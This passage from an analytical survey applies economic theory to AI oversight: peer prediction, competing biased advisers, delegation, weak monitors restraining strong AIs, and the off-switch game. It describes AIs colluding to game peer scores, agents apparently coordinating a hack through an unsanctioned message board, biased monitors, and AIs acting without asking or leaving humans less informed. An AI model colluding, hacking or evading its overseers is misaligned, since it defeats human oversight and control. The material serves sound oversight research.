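times the square of the difference between their actions. With η = 0.1, this multiplier is 4.5. If the biases are −0.1 and 0.1, the AIs would choose θ − 0.1 and θ + 0.1 without the fine. With it, they choose θ − 0.01 and θ + 0.01. Each moves towards the other to reduce its fine, and because they start on opposite sides of the truth at equal distances, they end up close to it.

In equilibrium, the difference between the actions is η(b₂ − b₁), which is 0.02 here. Dividing by η gives 0.2, and since the biases are equal and opposite, the overseer can work out that they are −0.1 and 0.1. Its loss is

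η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2,

or 0.0002, compared with 0.02 without the fine. A smaller η reduces the loss further, though it requires a larger fine.

If the biases aren't equal and opposite, the method still works as long as the overseer knows the curve that gives b₂ for each b₁, b₂ falls as b₁ rises, and one is zero when the other is. The reward then has a more complicated shape, which corrects each AI's incentives according to the biases implied by the AIs' disagreement.

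This condition rules out two AIs that are biased in the same direction. Suppose the biases are 0.1 and 0.3, and the overseer uses the fine for equal and opposite biases. The formula would again give a loss of 0.0002, but the AIs would choose θ + 0.19 and θ + 0.21, for a loss of 0.080. Because the actions still differ by 0.02, the overseer would wrongly conclude that the biases are −0.1 and 0.1. The AIs' agreement shows that they are near the truth only if the overseer already knows that they err in opposite directions. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to link rewards when the biases don't lie on a known curve.

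### Competition between biased advisers

The overseer may learn a lot from biased advisers even without rewarding them, if their biases differ in the right way. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when the overseer must learn at least two numbers, two or more advisers can generally reveal everything, however large their biases are. When there is only one number, full revelation can still be an equilibrium, but it depends on implausible responses to conflicting reports and breaks down if the advisers sometimes make mistakes.

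For example, suppose an overseer must set one budget for computing time and another for network access. Alice wants both budgets to be too large by the same amount. Bob wants too much computing time but has no bias about network access. The overseer asks Bob for the right total and Alice for the amount that should go to computing time. The overseer then gives the rest to network access.

Alice can only move resources from one budget to the other. With quadratic losses, exaggerating would gain her as much on one budget as it lost her on the other, and it would also make the division worse, so she does best by being honest. Since Alice fixes the computing budget, Bob's report affects only network access, where he wants what the overseer wants. So the overseer learns both numbers exactly, even though it couldn't believe either AI about everything.

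In this quadratic case, the advisers' biases must point in different directions. If Bob also wanted both budgets to be too large by the same amount, asking him would add nothing to what Alice can credibly say. The overseer must also know the direction of each bias to ask the right questions. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested the idea in laboratory games and confirmed that receivers could get more information from two senders than from one. How much they got depended on whether each sender's interests matched the receiver's on one of the dimensions and how many messages were available.

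*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition that some weighted average of the AIs' preferences must come close to the user's own. The user doesn't need to know how each AI is biased. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each of which favours good treatment but also one company's drugs. If every relevant company has an AI, the commercial preferences cancel out in the average, although no single AI is aligned.

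Suppose each AI's developer commits to how its model will respond, and the user knows this and makes the best use of all the models. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user does almost as well as with one perfectly aligned AI. If the average preference is always within ε of the user's, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user loses at most 2ε.

The proof is by contradiction. If the user were doing much worse than this, any one AI could greatly improve the user's outcome by switching to telling the user everything needed for the best decision. Because the user's preferences are close to an average of the AIs' preferences, the AIs would also gain on average from the switch. At least one of them would therefore be better off making it, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

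In the running example, AIs with biases of −0.1 and 0.3 meet the condition because giving three-quarters of the weight to the first produces an average bias of zero. AIs with biases of 0.1 and 0.3 do not, because every weighted average is at least 0.1. If every AI wants more permissions than it should have, adding more AIs won't help unless some of them want fewer than they should have.

This version of the theorem also requires a channel wide enough for an aligned AI to convey the best action. Collina and colleagues drop that requirement in another version, where the user evaluates all the AIs beforehand and then consults only the best one. The user then does about as well as they would with an aligned AI over the same channel. But they have to know how good their decisions would be with each AI, which is hard to measure when they can't observe the truth.

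The researchers also looked for suitable averages in data. In one test, a prompted language model stood in for the user, and they reworded its prompt to create up to 100 AIs with slightly different judgements about 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted average of these AIs matched the user much better than any single one. The same was true for film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. These results suggest that the condition can hold for ordinary differences of opinion. They are weaker evidence about aims that many models might acquire from similar training, because averaging wouldn't remove those aims.

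### Are the reports independent?

Peer prediction treats agreement among AIs' reports as evidence, on the assumption that the truth is the main thing the reports have in common. But the reports may also share mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model. With that much correlation, ten copies are about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

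Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how far the models share flaws. Two forecasters who sensibly answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would have the same error on each question. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

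*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. The models often chose the same one of the nine wrong options, and on seven of these questions at least 36 of them did. Some of those seven cases could be mistakes in the answer key, but an overseer who relied on agreement would have been confident in the shared answer every time.

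Shared habits can also make a false report score higher than a true one. Suppose half of all programs have tidy comments, whether or not they are sound, and Alice and Bob always notice this. If both say "good" for tidy programs and "bad" for untidy ones, each report predicts the other perfectly. Under the version of peer prediction that rewards only added information, each AI scores about 0.69, roughly 45 times its score for honestly reporting whether the program seems sound. Training on peer scores could therefore teach models to report whatever they find easiest to agree on. Qiu and colleagues partly tested for this by using participants from different model families, and peer prediction still worked best with weak experts.

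AIs could also agree on such a scheme deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The theorems about peer prediction and competing advisers cover only cases where one AI changes its behaviour alone, so they don't rule out collusion. Qiu and colleagues ran some tests with four participants, in which the deceptive ones followed the same instructions but didn't coordinate. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but two or three scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

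An overseer can make collusion less attractive by sometimes comparing an AI's report with a trusted reviewer's instead of another AI's, without revealing which comparison it will use. In the first example, suppose Alice and Bob have agreed to call every program "good". When Alice has a bad impression, she gains 0.07 by reporting it honestly if the overseer compares her with an honest reviewer, but loses 0.28 if it compares her with Bob. The overseer would have to use the trusted reviewer more than 80% of the time for Alice to break the agreement. It could use the reviewer only 10% of the time if it gave those comparisons about 40 times as much weight, but this again requires a reward large enough to matter to the AI.

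## Letting the AI decide instead of report

When an AI reports to an overseer who then decides, the overseer can use only the information the AI manages to communicate. Under delegation, the AI chooses the action itself, possibly within limits, so it can use everything it knows without communicating any of it, but its bias affects every action it takes.

In the running example, an AI with a free choice takes the action θ + b, and the overseer loses b², which is 0.0025 when b = 0.05. If the same AI sends a single report instead, it can credibly name only one of three intervals, and the overseer's loss is at best 0.0159, more than six times as much. Capping the AI's action at 1 − b = 0.95, the ideal cap from the sandbagging example, lowers the loss from 0.0025 to 0.0023.

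| Bias b | Best single report | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Bengt Holmström developed the theory of delegation in 1984 for a principal who can't pay an agent but can limit its choices. In 2002 Wouter Dessein compared delegation with cheap talk and found that delegation is better unless the two sides' interests are far apart. In this example, full delegation is better than a single report whenever the report would give the overseer any information, which requires b to be below 0.25. Full delegation is better than deciding without a report until b reaches about 0.29, and delegation with the best cap is better until b reaches 0.5.

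An overseer who makes the decision can correct for the AI's bias on average, so the overseer's actions aren't systematically too high. But the same bias makes the AI's report vague, and the lost detail does more harm than the bias would have done if the AI had decided.

Delegation can also work better than an honest report when the report is limited. If an unbiased AI can send one of k messages, the overseer loses 1/(12k²), so full delegation to a biased AI is better when its bias b is below about 0.29/k. For example, delegating to an AI with b = 0.05 is better than hearing from an honest AI that can choose among five messages, but worse than hearing from one that can choose among six. The advantage of delegation grows when a decision has many parts. If the overseer needs ten unrelated numbers and an honest AI can send ten bits in total, one for each number, the losses add up to 0.208. Delegating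 the whole decision to an AI with a bias of 0.05 on each number loses only 0.025.

Delegation works only if the overseer doesn't override the AI's choice. An AI that expects to be corrected will exaggerate, and its choice then becomes cheap talk. The overseer can commit to not overriding the choice by, for example, letting the AI act directly.

### When the comparison fails

Under squared error, a very bad action counts as only somewhat worse than a bad one, and disasters unrelated to b aren't counted at all. With b = 0.05, full delegation reduces the overseer's loss by 0.0134 per decision compared with the best report. Suppose that an AI with full authority occasionally does something that causes a loss of 100, on a scale where setting the action to 1 when it should be 0 causes a loss of 1. If this happens more than once in about 7,400 decisions, these losses outweigh the gain from delegating.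 To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the overseer would have to observe about 22,000 decisions without a disaster.

A cap helps if the overseer can list the disastrous actions in advance. Often it can't, because a command that is routine on a test server may be disastrous on a live one. The overseer could then delegate ordinary decisions and keep those where a mistake would be irreversible, if it can identify them.

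The other difficulty is that the overseer may not know the AI's bias. An overseer who keeps the decision can always ignore the report, so its expected loss never has to exceed 0.083, but full delegation has no such limit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that b is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 1. The expected loss under full delegation is then 0.102, which is worse than not consulting the AI. A cap of about 0.76 reduces the expected loss to 0.021, but it also restricts an AI that is probably almost harmless.

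Bergemann and colleagues study this kind of uncertainty with a model in which each training procedure gives the designer different beliefs about the AI's bias. They call the average of those beliefs "mean-alignment" and how narrowly they are spread "interpretability". They find that the two are complements, so improving one is worth more when the other is already good. This makes sense in terms of caps, because if the average bias is so large that the overseer will leave the AI little freedom anyway, knowing the bias more precisely changes little.

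### Several AIs with private costs

In the running example, the overseer can't pay the AI, so the overseer has to accept some bias in return for better-informed actions. *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2014) considers a case with payments, where a principal buys work from several agents who each privately know their own unit cost. The agents can send only a limited number of messages, in as many rounds as the principal likes. The paper proves that any scheme in which the principal sets the quantities is strictly worse than some scheme in which the agents choose their own.

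To see why, suppose an overseer buys testing from a single AI provider. A quantity q of testing is worth 2√q to the overseer, and each unit costs the provider θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2.

If the overseer sets the quantity without asking, it has to pay 2 per unit to be sure that the provider accepts. It does best to buy 0.25 units and keeps 0.5 after paying. If the provider first sends one bit saying whether its cost is high or low, the overseer can keep 0.536. But the overseer can also publish the payment rule

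√q + q/2 − 1/6

and let the provider choose q. A provider with a cost of 1 then supplies one unit, and a provider with a cost of 2 supplies a ninth of a unit. The overseer keeps 0.549 on average without receiving any message beforehand, and unlimited messages wouldn't let it keep more.

A limited set of messages can't separate every possible cost, so some range of costs must lead to the same messages. A principal who sets quantities has to demand the same amount from every agent in that range. If the agent chooses the quantity itself, it can produce more when its cost is at the low end of the range and less when it is at the high end.

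Even without that flexibility, an agent with a low cost can exploit the principal by claiming a higher one. The principal has to leave it some profit to prevent this, whoever sets the quantity. Economists account for this profit by replacing the true cost with a higher virtual cost, which is 2θ − 1 in the testing example. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012), in a draft with the same title, show that once the principal uses virtual costs, it can look for the best plan that the messages allow and ignore incentives. The best plan always assigns smaller quantities to agents with higher costs, so payments can make it worthwhile for agents to be honest and supply the planned quantities.

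The result holds only if the agents can vary their output separately. The principal's benefit must also show smooth diminishing returns and rise steeply enough near zero output that every agent should produce something, and the distribution of costs must be regular enough that virtual cost rises with true cost. The result doesn't cover the auctions described earlier, because there a single object goes to either Alice or Bob and neither can choose a quantity.

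#### Why the agents should talk to each other

When the value of one agent's work depends on the other's, messages are still useful, and the principal does best if the agents hear each other's messages directly. The 2012 draft illustrates this with two agents, here called Alice and Bob, who together produce 0, 1 or 2 units, worth 0, 38 and 50 respectively. Alice's cost per unit is 0 or 10, with equal probability. Bob's is 0, 30 or 100, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each can send one bit, and for now both are honest.

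With full information, the expected surplus is 12. If both speak at once, Bob has to divide his possible costs the same way whatever Alice's cost is. His best choice is to say whether his cost is 0, and the expected surplus falls by 2. If Alice speaks first, Bob can adapt his answer to her cost. When her cost is 0, he says whether his cost is 100, since they should produce something in both other cases. When her cost is 10, he says whether his cost is 0, since production is worthwhile only in that case. This reduces the loss to 1.5 without either of them sending more bits.

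Letting agents hear each other can create new opportunities to lie. In a conversation with several rounds, an agent can imitate one type after one reply and a different type after another, which it couldn't do in a single report. The plan in the example also makes honesty harder to secure because it sometimes has Alice produce more when her cost is higher. If Bob's cost is 0, they produce one unit when her cost is 0 and two when it is 10. If she knew Bob's cost was 0, no payment could keep her honest. But she reports before hearing from him, and on average she produces 0.75 units when her cost is low and 0.5 when it is high, so any bonus of up to 2.5 for reporting the low cost keeps her honest.

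Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that this kind of condition is enough in general. The condition is that, at each point in the conversation, among an agent's types that have sent the same messages so far, those with higher costs must expect to produce no more than those with lower costs. The best plan satisfies this automatically, so the principal gains nothing by hiding one agent's messages from another.

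#### When to release information gradually

The best pattern of conversation depends on what is limited. If the limit is on bits, either for each agent or in total, only one agent should speak in each round, because the agent that waits can base its next message on what it has just heard, as Bob did. The draft doesn't establish how many rounds are best in this case.

If the limit is on time, an agent that stays silent wastes part of the round, so both agents should send one bit at the same time, hear each other's bit, and repeat until time runs out. With time for three bits, an agent that sends them all together chooses among 8 messages. If it sends them one at a time, its second bit can depend on the other agent's first, and its third on the other agent's first two. Its plan then consists of seven yes-or-no choices (one for the first bit, two for the second, and four for the third), so there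 are 128 possible plans.

This analysis counts the time it takes to write messages but not to read them. For a human overseer of AI systems, reading is usually the slower part, because AIs write faster than people read. Letting the AIs exchange messages directly may still be a sensible way to spare the overseer that reading. Collusion is the greater worry, and neither this theory nor that of peer prediction rules it out. The principal must also be able to check the messages and the output before it pays.

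### When decisions have to fit together

AIs that decide separately may choose actions that are sensible on their own but don't fit together. Suppose two honest, unbiased AIs each maintain one module of a program. The right setting for the first is θ₁ and for the second θ₂, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each AI knows only its own. The overseer's loss is the squared error on each module plus δ times the squared difference between the two settings, so a larger δ means that the modules need to match more closely. The overseer has three options:

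| Weight on matching δ | Each AI sends the overseer one bit | Each AI decides without talking | The AIs exchange one bit and then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.133 | 0.089 |

Separate decisions are better than reports when δ is below 1 and worse when it is above 1. If the AIs exchange one bit each before deciding, they do better than with either method at every δ. They can use those bits to bring their settings closer together, and each can still use the details it had no room to send.

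Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek added bias to this problem in 2008. In their model, two division managers each know their own local conditions and care more about their own division than about the other. They can communicate only through cheap talk. Either they report to headquarters, which decides for both divisions, or they talk to each other and then decide separately.

When coordination becomes more important, the managers become less candid with headquarters and more candid with each other. Headquarters coordinates by moving both decisions towards a compromise, so each manager exaggerates to pull the compromise towards their own preference. When the managers decide for themselves, each manager wants the other to anticipate their decision, and a misleading message makes that harder. Delegation can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, as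 long as the managers' interests are close enough. Otherwise, headquarters does better by keeping the decisions.

For AI systems, this suggests that a need for coordination isn't enough reason to send every decision through a central overseer. The choice also depends on how much each AI favours its own task. An AI trained only on its own module's test results may be like a manager who cares only about one division.

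### A weak monitor in charge of a strong AI

An overseer who delegates to a strong AI may also use a weaker AI as a monitor to restrain it. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a monitor that can't do the task and doesn't know θ, but knows the strong AI's bias b, perhaps from reading its chain of thought. The monitor has its own bias, w, and prefers the action θ + w. The overseer knows w and decides how much power to give the monitor.

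Suppose w = 0.1 and the strong AI has b = 0.3. If the monitor can only approve or reject, approval lets the strong AI choose the action and rejection sets the action to 1/2. The monitor approves, since its loss is 0.04 from an action 0.2 above its ideal and would be 0.093 from rejection. The human's loss is 0.09 under approval and would be 0.083 under rejection, so the human would have preferred rejection.

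If the monitor can instead choose which actions to permit, it caps them at 0.9, which lowers the human's loss to 0.063. A human who knew b would set the cap at 0.7 and lose 0.054, but the monitor is also biased toward high actions, so it sets a looser cap.

A monitor that can design rewards has full control. It subtracts 0.4 from the strong AI's reward for each unit of the action, which lowers the AI's preferred action by 0.2, from θ + 0.3 to θ + 0.1. This is the action the monitor wants, and the human loses only 0.01.

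The order reverses when the strong AI is unbiased. The human loses nothing under approval. A monitor that chooses permissions sets a floor of 0.2 to raise the AI's lowest actions, and the human loses 0.003. A monitor that designs rewards raises every action by 0.1.

| The monitor's power | Human's loss if the strong AI has b = 0.3 | Human's loss if it has b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.09 | 0 |
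| Choose permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Design rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best choice depends on how likely the strong AI is to be biased (b = 0.3) rather than unbiased (b = 0). If the chance of bias is below about 9%, the human should only let the monitor approve or reject. Between 9% and 12%, permissions are best, and above 12% the human should let the monitor design rewards. Giving the monitor more power makes its knowledge more useful but also increases the effect of its own bias, so a more biased monitor should have less power.

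Developers already use versions of all three. A trusted model can review an untrusted model's output and replace it with a safe fallback, software can restrict which tools an agent may call, and one model's criticisms can help set another's rewards in training. However, none of these monitors can measure a bias exactly, and OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that a strong model's chain of thought may become harder to interpret.

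#### Using extreme actions to keep the monitor honest

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a scheme that reduces the human's loss to zero even when the human knows only how large w could be. The monitor reports the strong AI's bias instead of designing rewards freely, and the human's rules assign a fixed reward schedule to each report.

For actions between 0 and 1, the schedule cancels the reported bias, so the strong AI does best by choosing θ if the report is true. The schedule also permits two absurd actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0, each with a bonus slightly too small to tempt the AI when the report is true. If the monitor understates the bias, the AI takes the high action whenever θ is near 1. If the monitor overstates the bias, the AI takes the low action whenever θ is near 0.

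With w = 0.1, b = 0.3 and extreme actions of 1.8 and −0.8, the monitor would like to report 0.2 so that the strong AI ends up at θ + 0.1. The AI does end up there when θ is below 0.9, but above 0.9 it jumps to 1.8. The monitor's expected loss is 0.056 from lying and 0.01 from honesty, so it tells the truth and the human loses nothing.

The scheme depends on the monitor reading the bias exactly. If the monitor mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0, the strong AI takes the action 1.8 in 30% of cases, and the human's expected loss is 0.34, four times the loss from ignoring the AI. Even an error of 0.05 raises the loss to 0.036. If errors in both directions are equally likely, an error of more than about 0.015 makes the scheme worse than letting the monitor design rewards freely.

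Uncertainty about the monitor makes the threat more severe. The high action must be above about 1.56 if w could be as large as 0.1, and above about 2.6 if w could be 0.5. The human would be offering a powerful system a reward for an action nobody wants, and relying on a weaker system never to make the mistake that triggers it. The result is more useful as proof that a biased monitor's preferences need not limit what the human can achieve than as a design to build.

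### When an AI should wait for permission

An AI can also decide case by case whether to act or ask. In the off-switch game (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The AI wants what the human wants but doesn't know what that is, so it can always do best by waiting. That model assumes the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the AI sometimes shouldn't wait, even though it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

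In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs for both:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
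| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for the human's approval only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the AI waits, the human can infer that the code is modern and agrees to run it only on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75.

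If the AI could tell the human which kind of code it had, it could wait every time and the average would be 2. In general, an AI that can report everything it has seen never needs to act alone. But Garber and colleagues show that an extra message does not always make the AI defer more.

Their counterexample has an AI that may face either of two rare jobs, A and B, or a routine job, and a human who may be in any of four equally likely situations. The table gives the payoff from acting, multiplied by the probability of the job:

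| Human's situation | Rare job A | Rare job B | Routine job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(The published version has 1 where this table has 1.5. With 1, a plan in which the AI always waits ties with the plan in which it sometimes acts alone, and the larger figure breaks the tie.)

An AI that can't send messages should always wait. The human then agrees only in situation 4, and the average payoff is 7.5. Acting alone on routine jobs would lower it to 7.375.

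If the AI can send one bit, it does best by doing routine jobs without asking and using the bit to tell the human which rare job it faces. The human can then agree to job A in situations 1 and 4 and to job B in situations 2 and 4, which raises the average to 9.875. If the AI always waited, one message would have to cover two jobs, and the best possible average would be 9.75. With three messages, the AI can name every job, and it does best by always waiting again, with an average of 10.375.

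A single extra bit can turn an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. The extra bit makes it worth using separate messages for the two rare jobs, which leaves no message for the routine one. The AI then asks only about the rare jobs, which can be arbitrarily rare.

Giving the human more information can also lead the AI to ask less often. In a variant of the file example, the human at first knows only the first digit of the version number, and the AI should always wait. If the human can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the AI should run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the AI less information can also lead it to ask less often.

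In all these cases the AI acts alone because doing so raises a payoff that it shares with the human. Whether that is desirable depends on how well the payoff captures what the human wants, and Garber and colleagues warn that it may leave something out. They also assume that asking does not lower the payoff and that the human and the AI interact only once. If each question took up some of the human's attention, the AI would have a further reason to act alone.

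The human must also understand the AI's policy in order to interpret its silence. Someone who ignores what the AI's waiting implies can do worse with more information, so even an AI that shares their goals could have a reason to keep them less informed. An overseer therefore needs to know what else the AI was able to say before treating a fall in how often it asks for permission as a sign of worse alignment, or a rise as a sign of better alignment.
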